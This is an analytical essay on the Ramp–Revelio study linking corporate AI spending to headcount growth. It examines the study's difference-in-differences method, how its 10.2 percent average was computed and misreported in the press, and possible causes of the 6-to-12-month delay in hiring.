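# Delayed and spending-dependent job growth in the Ramp–Revelio study of AI adoption

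## The study, its data and its method

The Ramp–Revelio study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), is a working paper about employment at US firms after they start paying for generative AI. It linked AI spending to monthly headcounts at 21,559 firms. The study reported that firms that spent heavily on AI per employee added staff faster than comparable firms that had not yet adopted AI, and that this faster growth first appeared 6 to 12 months after adoption. Firms that spent lightly showed no detectable change.

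The paper came out on 30 June 2026, during a run of layoffs that employers blamed on AI. Companies had announced 87,714 such cuts by the end of May, 22 percent of the year's layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiled the count, which Ellison cited in the trade outlet Forkast. Dunham (2026), in *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, discussed the new result alongside 21,000 job cuts at Oracle and layoffs at Snap, Cisco and Block. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* opens with Block, whose chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had given AI as a reason for laying off 40 percent of the staff.

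Counts of this kind record the reasons employers gave for layoffs, which many economists distrust. Some of the layoffs probably freed up cash for AI investment or undid over-hiring from the pandemic, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Till von Wachter, an economist at UCLA, told Fortune (2026) that AI's true share of the layoffs has been "notoriously hard to pin" down. The Ramp–Revelio data instead show which firms bought AI and how their headcounts then changed. *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its title than the study's design supports. The study compares firms with other firms, so its result does not include jobs that disappear at the competitors or suppliers of AI-buying firms.

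### The authors and their employers

Ara Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist, Ryan Stevens is its director of applied science, and Lisa Simon is chief economist at Revelio Labs, so all three work for the companies that supplied the data. They thank several outside economists for comments, including Nick Bloom and Martha Gimbel, but the publisher is Ramp Economics Lab, which calls itself "a think tank from Ramp". According to EconPapers' *Ramp Economics Lab Working Papers*, the paper was the only one in the lab's working-paper series in July 2026, and Kharazian maintains the series. In early December the lab's website still dated the jobs results to June.

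Ramp sells corporate cards, bill payment and expense software. When it raised money at a $44 billion valuation in June 2026, Ramp (2026) reported more than 70,000 customers and $200 billion a year in purchases. Sacra estimates in *$1.5B/year corporate card neolab* that about 70 percent of Ramp's revenue comes from interchange, the fee that merchants pay on card transactions. Ramp also charges for its software per user, at $15 a month on one plan in October 2026, according to Sacra. So Ramp earns more when its customers spend more, and probably also when they hire.

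Ramp has a particular stake in AI spending. The June funding announcement described tokens, the units of text by which AI providers bill, as the fastest-growing cost in business, and Ramp sells a tool for tracking that cost. SiliconANGLE's *Ramp targets AI's fastest-growing cost with expanded token spend tracking* (2026) reports that Ramp expanded the tool two weeks after the jobs paper came out. Kharazian's letter announcing the study, Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, advised business owners who had tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it", which suits Ramp's commercial interests. But Ramp also promotes spending less on AI. Surana's *AI spend moves fast. Know where your next AI dollar is going* offered the average business potential savings of 12 percent on its monthly AI bill.

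Revelio Labs sells data on headcounts, hires and departures. Its customers include investors, corporate strategists, HR teams, academics and governments, according to Revelio Labs' *Company Overview*. The company seems to care more about showing that its data can answer the question than about which answer it gives. In July 2026 it launched a monthly tracker of AI's effects on work, and Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC* (2026) described both growth at AI-adopting firms and weaker employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. None of this makes the estimates wrong, but Ramp and Revelio own the firm-level records, so an outside economist who doubts a choice in the analysis cannot rerun it without their help.

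### Payments and profiles

Most earlier research had no direct record of which firms use AI. Economists instead scored occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could perform. Unlike these scores, payment records can distinguish between two firms with identical staff when only one has bought AI.

Ramp's records cover its customers' card and bill payments, with the date, the amount, the merchant and often the individual items on the bill. Kharazian and colleagues added these up by firm and month. They identified AI spending using the vendor classification behind the Ramp AI Index, a monthly measure of AI adoption which, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 US businesses. The classification covers language models, coding agents, API tokens (AI that a firm's own software calls directly), rented computing power for AI, image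 and video generators, and AI search tools. The records do not include employees' use of free chatbots or subscriptions that the firm pays for outside Ramp.

The headcounts come from online professional profiles, on sites such as LinkedIn. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) explains how the company turns profiles into national employment figures, and the firm-level figures involve the same kind of work. Revelio removes fake accounts, merges duplicates, and combines different spellings of an employer, such as "BofA" and "Bank of America", into one company. It then weights the remaining profiles, because office workers are far more likely to have one than manual workers. For example, if an engineer in California has a 90 percent chance of appearing online, each one observed counts as 1.1 workers, and if a nurse in Vermont has a 25 percent chance, each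 counts as four. The study's outcome is total headcount, although Dunham described it as white-collar headcount. For manual work, the total depends much more on the weights than on observed people.

Revelio's figures are fairly good at the national level. Revelio reports that its monthly employment changes correlate with the official payroll survey at 0.74 in one passage and 0.80 in another. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* describes Revelio's statistics as one of three prominent private substitutes when a government shutdown stopped the official numbers in autumn 2025. Small errors that average out in national totals can still distort a single firm's headcount. The heavy spenders in this study had about 27 employees on average, so one person who forgets to update a profile shifts such a firm's headcount by almost 4 percent. Such errors mostly add noise, and would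 bias the result only if they differed between firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not.

A known weakness of the profile data is that people are slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, especially after a layoff. Revelio Labs therefore uses a model to predict recent moves that profiles don't yet show. The study's data begin in January 2021 and, as a further precaution, end in February 2026, four months before publication.

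The authors joined the two sources by matching Ramp customers to Revelio companies with exactly the same web domain. When several Revelio companies shared a domain, the authors chose between them by name similarity and size. Each Ramp customer could match only one Revelio company, and vice versa.

A matched firm qualified once it had spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp, on anything, for six consecutive months. After that, the study counted only months in which the firm spent at least $5,000 and had at least five employees by Revelio's weighted estimate. These rules exclude dormant accounts and very small firms. They also drop firms that collapse instead of recording their headcount as zero, so the estimates describe only firms that were still operating and using Ramp. This applies to both adopters and comparison firms, but if the two groups fail at different rates, the headcount estimates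 do not capture that difference.

### What counts as adopting AI

A firm's adoption month is the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 a month on AI vendors. For example, a firm that pays AI vendors $40 in January, $120 in February, $150 in March and $110 in April adopted in February. A firm that pays $900 in February, nothing in March, $300 in April and $300 in May, and then cancels, does not count as an adopter. It spent more than three times as much as the first firm, but never had three qualifying months in a row.

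The rule screens out one-off experiments by single employees, as the authors intended, but it is still easy to meet. The $100 minimum applies to the whole firm, so five seats at $20 each are enough at a company of any size. A firm that meets the rule counts as an adopter for the rest of the data, even if it cancels everything in month four. The never-adopters, which are firms that never meet the rule in the data, may include some whose staff use AI every day on free or personal accounts.

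The authors ranked adopting firms by AI spending per employee in their first three months of adoption, then labeled the top third heavy adopters and the rest light adopters. To receive either label, a firm had to adopt at least three months after it first qualified, so that it had some history before adoption. The final sample has 1,664 heavy adopters, 3,969 light adopters and 15,926 never-adopters.

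### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a group of firms adopts AI in January. They averaged 50 employees the December before and 60 a year later. Over the same year, a comparison group that did not adopt AI grew from an average of 40 employees to 44.

| | Month before adoption | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Comparison firms | 40 | 44 | +4 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's change from the adopters' change. If adopters grow from 50 to 60 employees while firms without AI grow from 40 to 44, the method gives an estimate of 10 − 4 = 6 employees. Comparing only the final sizes would credit AI with 16 employees, even though adopters already had 10 more before they bought it. Looking only at the adopters' growth would credit AI with all 10 added employees and ignore the growth at firms without it.

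Proportions make more sense here because the firms differ in size. The comparison firms grew by 10 percent. If the adopters had grown at the same rate, they would have reached 55. They reached 60, which is 9.1 percent more.

Kharazian and colleagues do this with the natural logarithm of headcount, because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers. In the example, ln(60/50) − ln(44/40) = 0.182 − 0.095 = 0.087 log points. The formula exp(b) − 1 converts a coefficient b to a percentage, and exp(0.087) − 1 is the same 9.1 percent.

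The estimate depends on the figure of 55, which nobody can observe because it describes what the adopters would have done without AI. The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without AI the adopters would have grown at the same rate as the comparison firms, even if the two groups started at different sizes. If the adopters were about to grow by 20 percent anyway, the true effect in the example is zero, but the method still returns 9.1 percent.

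### Firms that adopt at different dates

In the example all the adopters start together, but the firms in the study started at different times from late 2022 onward. This creates a problem that economists overlooked for years. They usually used a single regression, known as two-way fixed effects, which gives every firm and every month its own constant and estimates one effect of adoption from what is left over. Part of that estimate comes from comparing later adopters with earlier ones. If one firm adopts in January 2023 and is still growing because of AI when another adopts in January 2025, the regression subtracts the first firm's growth from the second's. Adoption then looks weaker than it was, and can even look harmful. The distortion is worst when effects build up slowly, as this study reports they do.

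The econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a way around this in 2021, and Kharazian and colleagues adopted it. It breaks the problem into many small comparisons, each of which looks like the four-number example. The starting point is a cohort, meaning all firms with the same adoption month. For a cohort that adopts in month g, and any later month t, the effect is

ATT(g, t) = (the cohort's average change in log headcount from month g − 1 to month t) − (the average change over the same months among firms that adopt after t)

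ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", meaning the effect on firms that adopted. To estimate the six-month effect for firms that adopted in March 2024, the authors compare their growth from February to September 2024 with growth over the same months at firms that had not adopted by the end of September. They repeat this for every cohort and month, line up the results by months since adoption, from 12 before to 24 after, and average across cohorts. They also adjust for industry sector, since software and finance firms adopt early. They tried further controls, including earlier growth, but left them out because they barely improved the fit before adoption.

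The study compares adopters with not-yet adopters, which are firms that adopt AI later, and uses data on the latter only from the months before they adopt. Firms that never adopt would have made a far larger comparison group, but they were growing more slowly than adopters well before any AI purchase. A firm that buys AI in 2024 is likely to be more similar to one that buys it in 2025 than to one that never does.

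The authors also compare heavy adopters only with future heavy adopters, and light adopters only with future light ones. A firm with no AI in mid-2024 can therefore already be classed as "heavy" because of what it will spend in 2025.

The study also runs out of comparison firms before its data end. A firm needs three observed months of AI spending to get its label, so the latest labelled adopters started in December 2025, and November 2025 is the last month with any not-yet adopters for comparison. Therefore, only firms that adopted by November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, can contribute to the estimate for month 24.

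The parallel-trends assumption here is that, without AI, the firms in a cohort would have grown at the same rate as later adopters in the same spending group, after adjusting for sector. Comparing adopters with later adopters accounts for many differences between kinds of firm, but not for the timing of adoption. If firms tend to buy AI when they are about to expand, such as just after raising money, early buyers will expand first and the method will attribute that earlier growth to AI.

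No test can show for certain what would have happened without AI, but the months before adoption offer a partial check. If the two groups were on the same path, the estimated gap between them in those months should be close to zero. The authors set the gap to zero in the month before adoption and look at the eleven months before that, from month −12 to month −2. A pre-period flag marks a month in which the gap was statistically significant, meaning that its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. The fewer the flags, the more believable it is that the groups would have stayed on the same path without AI. Even a lack of flags doesn't prove this, since two groups can move together for a year and then diverge for reasons unrelated to AI.

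### The average effects

The paper's main result is the average estimated effect over months 0 to 24 after adoption, calculated separately for each spending group. For heavy adopters it is 0.097 log points, or 10.2 percent more employees than if they had followed the comparison firms' path. For light adopters it is −0.006 log points, which is not statistically significant. Three of the eleven months before adoption are flagged for heavy adopters and none for light adopters, so the pre-adoption check is weaker for heavy adopters.

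The standard errors are 0.022 for heavy adopters and 0.016 for light ones. They imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 5.5 to 15 percent for heavy adopters and about −3.7 to +2.6 percent for light adopters. The light adopters' range rules out a gain close to that of the heavy adopters but allows a small effect in either direction. The gap between the two groups is 0.103 log points, with a standard error of about 0.027 if they are treated as independent sets of firms, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

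The 10.2 percent figure is heavy adopters' headcount growth relative to not-yet adopters, averaged over 25 months. It does not measure how much a typical heavy adopter grew, because the not-yet adopters were changing size too. It is also not the gap at the two-year mark, because the monthly estimates start near zero and end several times higher. Ramp's letter, if read literally, is therefore wrong on both points when it describes companies growing "headcount 10% over the two years following adoption".

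## How the 6-to-12-month delay appears in the estimates

The average effect of 10.2 percent pools 25 monthly estimates that differ widely. There was almost no gap between heavy adopters and not-yet adopters in the adoption month, but two years later the estimated gap was more than 50 percent. Kharazian and colleagues report six of the monthly estimates in their text. The last column of the table converts them into numbers of employees for a firm that would otherwise have stayed at 27, the average size of a heavy adopter before adoption.

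| Months since adoption | Gap in log points | Gap in percent | Extra employees at a firm of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 20.7 | 5.6 |
| 18 | 0.277 | 31.9 | 8.6 |
| 24 | 0.452 | 57.1 | 15.4 |

Each row gives the cumulative gap since the month before adoption. Both groups may have been growing at month 3, so the small gap does not mean that heavy adopters had stopped hiring. The median heavy adopter had grown by 8.9 percent in the year before it bought AI.

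The delay is a finding about heavy adopters only, because the paper's text has no monthly figures for light adopters and their average effect is close to zero.

### When the growth starts

Kharazian and colleagues write that the earliest signs of growth emerge "roughly 6-12 months after adoption". In the letter announcing the study, Kharazian wrote more firmly that firms "don't increase their headcount until 6-12 months following adoption". Some press coverage was just as firm. Wood (2026), in *AI Isn't Killing Jobs*, told investors that a company buying AI seats in January might see no change in its organization chart until the fall. Dunham reported that companies typically see no gains "for at least six months to a year".

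The estimates don't fit the firmer versions of the claim that job growth is delayed by 6 to 12 months. By month 6 the employment gap is already 0.071 log points, nearly three quarters of the paper's main result of 0.097. If the company in Wood's example, which buys AI in January, followed the average path, it would have about 7 percent more staff by July than without AI.

The delay is clearer from how fast the gap widens than from its size. The gap widened by about 0.006 log points a month over the first three months, then by 0.017 a month between months 3 and 6, 0.020 between months 6 and 12, and 0.015 between months 12 and 18. The widening therefore sped up between months 3 and 6 and changed little in pace over the next year. Going by these numbers alone, the slow period lasted about three months, perhaps a little longer, since the text has no figures for months 4 and 5.

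The text gives no standard errors for individual months. An estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The month-6 estimate is therefore significant if its standard error is below 0.036, and the month-3 estimate only if its standard error is below 0.010. The standard error of the 25-month average is 0.022, but that is a poor guide to any single month. A single month has less data behind it, which raises the standard error, but headcounts drift apart less in three months than in two years, which lowers it. Most likely, the month-6 estimate is significant and the month-3 estimate is not, which would explain why the range starts at six months. The paper does not state how that lower end was chosen.

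The paper also plots the full path with confidence intervals. The chart shows a flat start, then a long climb with more uncertainty toward the end. Its vertical axis runs from −80 to +80, in hundredths of a log point, so the rise from 2 at month 3 to 7 at month 6 takes up about 3 percent of the chart's height. This makes the chart too coarse to date the start of the climb to within a month or two.

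The gap can become statistically significant months after growth begins, so a sharper chart would be of limited help in dating the start. Suppose the true gap widens by exactly 0.01 log points a month from the day of adoption, and every monthly estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The gap first becomes significant at month 6, when it reaches 0.06. With four times as many firms, the standard error would be half as large and the gap would become significant at month 3. Growth starts at adoption in both cases, but the delay would appear longer in the smaller study.

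Looking through 25 monthly intervals for the first one that excludes zero also raises the chance of mistaking random error for the start of an effect, because an ordinary 95 percent interval allows for error in only one month at a time. The 2018 working-paper version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, the article behind the study's method, recommends wider bands that cover the entire path with 95 percent probability. Kharazian and colleagues used month-by-month intervals for their pre-adoption checks, and probably for the chart as well.

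A direct test of the delay would compare how much the gap widened in months 0 to 3 with how much it widened in months 6 to 9, and report a standard error for the difference. If the later gain were clearly larger, growth would have accelerated, whether or not any single month's estimate was significant. The paper doesn't include this test. It also has three pre-period flags for heavy adopters, so even a real gap of 0.02 at month 3 might be unrelated to AI.

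The estimated path supports a slow start followed by faster growth that was probably under way by month 6. It does not support telling a firm to expect no job growth for half a year. The authors attribute the slow start to learning, which is one of several possible explanations.

### Why the average is 10 percent and the last estimate 57 percent

The 10.2 percent average and the 57 percent estimate at month 24 come from the same analysis. The estimates start near zero and keep rising, so their average is well below the final value, but this explains only part of the difference. Linear interpolation between the six published points gives a simple average of about 0.19 log points, or 21 percent, over months 0 to 24. The paper's average is 0.097 log points, about half of that.

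The rest comes from the weights. Kharazian and colleagues describe their average as the "simple" aggregate. In the manual for the software that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method usually runs on, RDocumentation's *aggte*, "simple" means an average of all the separate cohort-and-month effects, with larger cohorts counting for more. Sorted by months since adoption, this becomes

average effect = (N₀b₀ + N₁b₁ + … + N₂₄b₂₄) / (N₀ + N₁ + … + N₂₄)

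Here b₆, for example, is the estimate six months after adoption, and N₆ is the number of firms in the cohorts that have an estimate for that month. N is smaller for later months because recent adopters have not reached them. A firm that adopted in November 2023 counts in all 25 months, while one that adopted in August 2025 counts only in months 0 to 3, when the gap was still tiny. Each recent adopter therefore lowers the average, even if it will follow the same path as the early adopters.

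The paper does not report the N for each month, so nobody outside can reproduce the 0.097 exactly. Two rough checks come close to it:

- Heavy adopters had 13.4 months of data after adoption on average, and the plain average of the interpolated path over months 0 to 13 is about 0.09.
- If the number of firms halved with every six months since adoption, the weighted average over all 25 months would be about 0.095. Months 18 to 24 would then carry 7 percent of the weight, compared with 28 percent in the plain average.

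So the two figures are compatible, and the estimates near 57 percent hardly affect the headline.

Neither way of averaging is wrong. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025) presents the plain average over all months since adoption as one of many possible summaries. But the choice can change the estimate substantially. In RDocumentation's worked example on employment in US counties, the simple average gives an effect of −0.040, while averaging by time since the start of treatment gives −0.077 from the same data. As in the Ramp–Revelio study, the estimated effects in that example are larger in the later periods, and fewer places have been observed for that long.

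Callaway and Sant'Anna advised against the simple average in 2018 unless the effect is the same for every cohort and at every time. They objected partly because it gives cohorts with longer records more weight than their size justifies, since those cohorts contribute more monthly estimates. If early adopters also benefit more, the average overstates the benefit to a typical adopter. In the Ramp–Revelio data, this works against the downward pull of the many early months, but the size of this effect can't be determined without the cohort-level estimates.

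The average also depends on when the data end. Kharazian and colleagues plan to add another year of data. If every firm follows the path in the table, firms that had reached only month 3 would then reach month 15, and their later, larger gaps would enter the average. Unless enough new adopters offset this, the headline estimate would rise well above 10 percent even though nothing about AI or hiring had changed. Comparing the monthly paths in the two editions would help show whether AI's effect has grown.

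### How "10 percent in two years" spread

Most coverage of the study describes the average as if it were total growth. The error starts in the paper, which interprets the coefficient of 0.097 to mean that the top spenders "grew headcount 10.2 percent in the two years after adoption". Kharazian's letter repeated the error. Fortune wrote that the top spenders had expanded their staff by 10 percent over two years. Wood, Dunham, TechRadar's *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* and PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* all include versions of this claim.

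Kerravala (2026), in *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals*, came closest to the actual result. Kerravala explained that the study compared adopters with similar firms that had not yet adopted AI, and described a gap that was negligible at adoption and much larger by 12 to 18 months. But Kerravala also gave 10.2 percent as the increase over the first 24 months, which cannot be right if the gap was already about 21 percent at month 12.

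One reader of the Ramp Economics Lab newsletter calculated that the claim, taken literally, implied growth of about 5 percent in the first year and 4 percent in the second, and asked whether that was correct. The reply addressed the $100 spending minimum but not the growth rates.

The misreading matters because it makes the result look more modest, and so more believable, than it is. A small firm might well get 5 percent extra growth a year from a useful new tool, but the published path implies 21 percent after one year. A firm of 27 people with the heavy adopters' average spending of $33.67 per employee per month pays about $11,000 a year for AI. The 5.6 extra employees in the month-12 row would cost it about $700,000 a year at the heavy adopters' average salary. Spending on AI did rise after the first three months, and cheap tools can have large effects, but a gap this wide is a reason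 to suspect that something else, such as new funding, was driving both the hiring and the AI purchases.

### Which firms each month describes

The group of firms behind the estimates changes from month to month, so the two-year path does not track a single group. The paper does not list which cohorts can contribute to which month, so the dates below are inferred from its rules.

The last firms labelled as heavy adopters start in December 2025, so there are no comparison firms after November 2025. A cohort can therefore provide an estimate for a given number of months after adoption only if it reached that point by November 2025.

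| Months since adoption | Latest adoption month that can contribute |
|---|---|
| 0 | November 2025 |
| 3 | August 2025 |
| 6 | May 2025 |
| 12 | November 2024 |
| 18 | May 2024 |
| 24 | November 2023 |

The month-24 estimate therefore covers firms that started paying for AI between late 2022 and November 2023, while the month-0 estimate also covers firms that started over the next two years. Many heavy adopters started too late to be included even in the month-12 estimate. If their average of 13.4 months since adoption is measured to the end of the data, their average adoption date was around January 2025, two months too late for the month-12 estimate.

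The comparison firms also change. A firm can serve as a comparison three months after a cohort adopts if it adopts at least four months later than that cohort, but at month 24 it has to adopt at least 25 months later. The reason to use later adopters is that they should resemble earlier ones, which is more plausible for firms that bought AI four months apart than for firms that bought it more than two years apart. The comparison therefore gets weaker toward the end of the path, where the estimates are largest.

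The comparison group also becomes small by month 24. For firms that adopted in November 2023, the month-24 estimate uses a single comparison cohort, the heavy adopters of December 2025. That cohort may contain only a few dozen firms, since the study has 1,664 heavy adopters over roughly three years, an average of about 45 a month. Earlier cohorts have more comparison firms at month 24 because their two years ended sooner, but those firms also adopted more than two years after the cohort they are compared with.

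Kharazian and colleagues warn that the late estimates have wider confidence intervals because fewer firms have been observed for that long. The wider intervals reflect random error but do not account for the possibility that firms that adopted AI in 2023 differed from later adopters.

### How a changing mix can bend the path

Each point on the path is an average of only the cohorts observed for that long, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. When a cohort drops out, the average can move even if no firm's growth has changed.

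A hypothetical study has two cohorts. The early cohort has 100 firms and 24 months of data after adoption, and its gap with the comparison firms widens by 0.02 log points every month from the start. The late cohort has 300 firms and 12 months of data, and it gains nothing from AI.

| Months since adoption | Early cohort (100 firms) | Late cohort (300 firms) | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 |
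| 12 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 0.36 | no data | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.48 | no data | 0.48 |

No firm in the example had a delay. The early firms grew faster from the first month, and the late firms never did. The average rises after month 12 only because the late cohort drops out of it, so someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that AI takes a year to produce large gains.

In the Ramp–Revelio data, cohorts drop out one at a time, so the effect would be a gradual bend rather than a jump. The nine cohorts that adopted from December 2024 to August 2025 drop out between month 3 and month 12, the same period in which the reported growth appears.

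The changing mix of cohorts would exaggerate the delay if the heavy adopters of 2023 gained more relative to their comparison firms than the heavy adopters of 2025 did, because the estimated path would then rise too steeply. This is plausible, since companies that spent heavily on AI within a year of ChatGPT's release may have been unusually ambitious or well funded. But AI tools improved a great deal over those two years, and if later adopters gained more from them, the changing mix would hide part of the true rise.

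The average effect across cohorts can mislead because later cohorts drop out of it. In Callaway and Sant'Anna's three-cohort example, the effect of treatment shrinks over time in every cohort, but the average rises as later cohorts drop out because the cohorts that started earlier have larger effects.

The county data on RDocumentation may show the same thing on a small scale. The data end in 2007, and the treated counties started in 2004, 2006 or 2007. Only the 2004 group has estimates for two and three years after the start, and its average effect, −0.080, is about three times the size of the other two groups' effects. The estimated effect goes from −0.051 at one year to −0.137 at two years, just when the 2006 group drops out. Some of that change may come from the effect really growing over time and some from losing the 2006 group, but the average path alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

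Kharazian and colleagues could check whether the changing mix of cohorts produces the delay by following a fixed set of cohorts. They would keep only the heavy adopters that started by November 2024, all of which have data for months 0 to 12, and estimate the path over those months. The software has an option for this, but the paper does not include such an estimate. If the path for the fixed set still stayed flat for the first few months and then climbed, the changing mix could not be the reason. If it climbed steadily from month 0, the delay in the published path would be largely a product of the mix.

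Callaway and Sant'Anna point out that a longer window leaves fewer cohorts. Following a fixed set of firms for the full 24 months would mean keeping only those that adopted by November 2023. The 12-month window is long enough to examine a 6-to-12-month delay, and it keeps a further year of adopters.

Even with a fixed set of cohorts, the set of firms can change, because firms drop out when they fall below the study's minimums for headcount or Ramp spending. Many heavy adopters are presumably small enough that a few departures can take them below five employees. When a shrinking firm drops out, average growth among the remaining firms rises. To check whether this favors one group, the study could repeat the fixed-cohort estimate using only the adopters and comparison firms that stayed in the data throughout, and report how many firms each group had lost by month 12.

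## Explanations for the delay and how to tell them apart

Kharazian and colleagues attribute the slow start to a "learning curve". Employees first find tasks that AI does well, good practice then spreads between teams, and the firm changes its workflows to suit. After that, it can make new investments and hire. This is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the delay it is meant to explain. They inferred it from the shape of the headcount path, and their data contain no measure of learning, such as how many employees use AI or how often.

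The delay in job growth has possible explanations besides learning. Firms need time to recruit, heavy adopters' AI spending rose after the first three months, AI tools improved a great deal in 2024 and 2025, and people update their online profiles late. Most of these would produce patterns that learning would not, and Ramp and Revelio could check for many of those patterns with records they already hold.

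### What the authors and commentators proposed

Kharazian and colleagues present the learning curve tentatively in the working paper. They introduce their sequence of best practices, new workflows, investment and hiring with "perhaps", and write in the conclusion that the mechanism "remains unresolved". They list seven ways AI might have led to growth, including faster product development, more productive salespeople and new lines of business, and say they don't know which matter. Kharazian dropped the "perhaps" in the letter and presented the learning curve as a finding.

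In an interview with Dunham, Kharazian gave two likely reasons for the delay: workforce changes take time to work through an organization, and companies have to figure out how to integrate AI before they know where to invest. Only the second reason is about learning. The first would delay hiring after any decision to expand, even one unrelated to AI.

The letter also suggests why AI might lead small firms to hire. A small firm may have no engineering or finance team. If AI lowers the fixed cost of building software, handling administration or supporting customers, the firm can take on work that would previously have meant paying several new salaries before the work earned anything. Kharazian thinks this is ultimately how adopting AI increases headcount. This explains the growth better than the delay, because a tool could start lowering these costs in the month the firm buys it. The delay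 would need a further explanation, such as time spent learning or recruiting.

Two ideas from the commentary on the study don't directly address the delay. PYMNTS connected the study to a remark by OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, that people may buy more of something when its price falls. Fortune reported a response to the study from Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who said adopters may grow by taking market share from firms without AI. Such a shift could start slowly because customers usually change suppliers gradually, but Brynjolfsson was discussing total employment, not timing.

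Most commentary on the delay itself repeats the paper's explanation. Big Technology quoted the sentence with "perhaps" and added no explanation. Wood repeated the learning-curve explanation and concluded that a quarterly review of AI spending can be too short to capture the benefits. Kerravala, an industry analyst, added some outside support from conversations with executives, saying that companies spend the first year on experiments and integration and see the payoff once they have made AI part of how they work. The estimates don't fit that timetable well, because the gap was already about 21 percent at month 12, so much of the payoff came during that first year.

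Dunham suggested that organizations that see no productivity gains from AI may be earlier on the curve. But the light adopters had used AI for slightly longer than the heavy adopters, 14.7 months on average compared with 13.4, and their headcount showed no detectable change, so time since purchase is evidently not enough. Kharazian and colleagues account for this by proposing a minimum level of spending as well as a learning curve. Together, these two ideas can explain almost any firm's lack of growth, since it either spent too little or hasn't waited long enough.

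The Ramp–Revelio study also concludes that a few months of experimental spending do not seem to be enough to produce job growth. Its design cannot show this, because a firm that cancels its AI tools in month four still counts as an adopter. If learning drives the growth, firms that cancelled early should have grown less than firms that continued. That comparison would be worth making, although firms in financial trouble are more likely both to cancel and to stop hiring.

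### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) presents the economic theory closest to the Ramp–Revelio study's own explanation. It concerns general purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. To benefit from one, a firm has to design new processes, train workers, adapt software and give its managers experience. This work is an investment because it takes working time now and brings benefits later. But it rarely appears on a balance sheet, so standard productivity statistics leave it out.

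In one of the paper's examples, a company moves its orders online. Its staff spend time building the ordering system and teaching customers to use it. Meanwhile, the company produces less of its usual output, so its measured productivity falls even though it is building something valuable. Once the system works, the same staff can handle more orders and measured productivity rises, with no recorded investment to explain the improvement. A chart of measured productivity would dip and then climb, roughly like the letter J.

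For a single type of capital, the error in measured productivity growth is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here λ/z is the value a firm creates per dollar of recorded investment, zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of output, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and the capital stock. For software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed a λ/z of 10 in their main calculation, which means each recorded dollar comes with nine dollars of unrecorded costs, such as training and reorganization.

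Suppose recorded investment is 2 percent of output and grows by 8 percent a year while the capital stock grows by 5 percent. The error is 9 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0054, so measured productivity growth is 0.54 percentage points too low. If investment growth later slows to 2 percent while the capital stock still grows by 5 percent, measured growth is 0.54 points too high. Measured gains therefore come late partly because firms need time to reorganize and partly because the statistics don't count what they are building.

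The theory does not predict when firms will hire. Its model attaches adjustment costs only to capital and assumes firms can change labor freely at any time, so the number of workers does not affect the timing. A firm going through a J-curve could hire early, to get people who can build the new processes. It could also hire late, once the processes produce gains, or not at all, if its existing staff can handle the extra work.

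The time scales are also very different. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that factories took a generation to reorganize around electricity, and they estimate that the J-curve for software began in the 1990s and was still in its early phase in 2017. The journal version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official measure, counting unrecorded investments in hardware and software. A firm of 27 people with a cheap tool could adjust much faster. But the theory doesn't predict a six-month delay, so the J-curve makes a learning delay more plausible in general without supporting this particular one.

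McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve inside firms, using Census Bureau surveys of US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. At first, productivity was 1.33 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in their index of AI use. Measurement does not fully explain the losses, because the plants also built up stocks of unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Over four years, greater AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5 percent. The surveys do not record the year a firm adopted AI, so they cannot be used to date the turning point.

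The published Ramp–Revelio estimates for the adoption month and month 3 show no such early loss of staff among heavy adopters. The difference may come from the kind of firm. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the necessary changes cause the most friction at established firms. The heavy adopters are mostly small and often backed by venture capital. If the learning account is right, the delay should be longer at older and larger firms. This could be tested, but Kharazian and colleagues estimated the average effect separately by sector, not by age or size.

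### Recruiting time

A firm that decides to expand on the day it buys AI still has to advertise, interview candidates and wait for them to leave their current jobs. If a firm of 27 people decides at adoption to hire two more, and they start in month 4, its headcount is unchanged through month 3 and 7.4 percent higher from month 4 onward. Those figures are close to the published estimates for months 3 and 6, so hiring time could explain the delay even if the firm didn't need time to learn to use AI.

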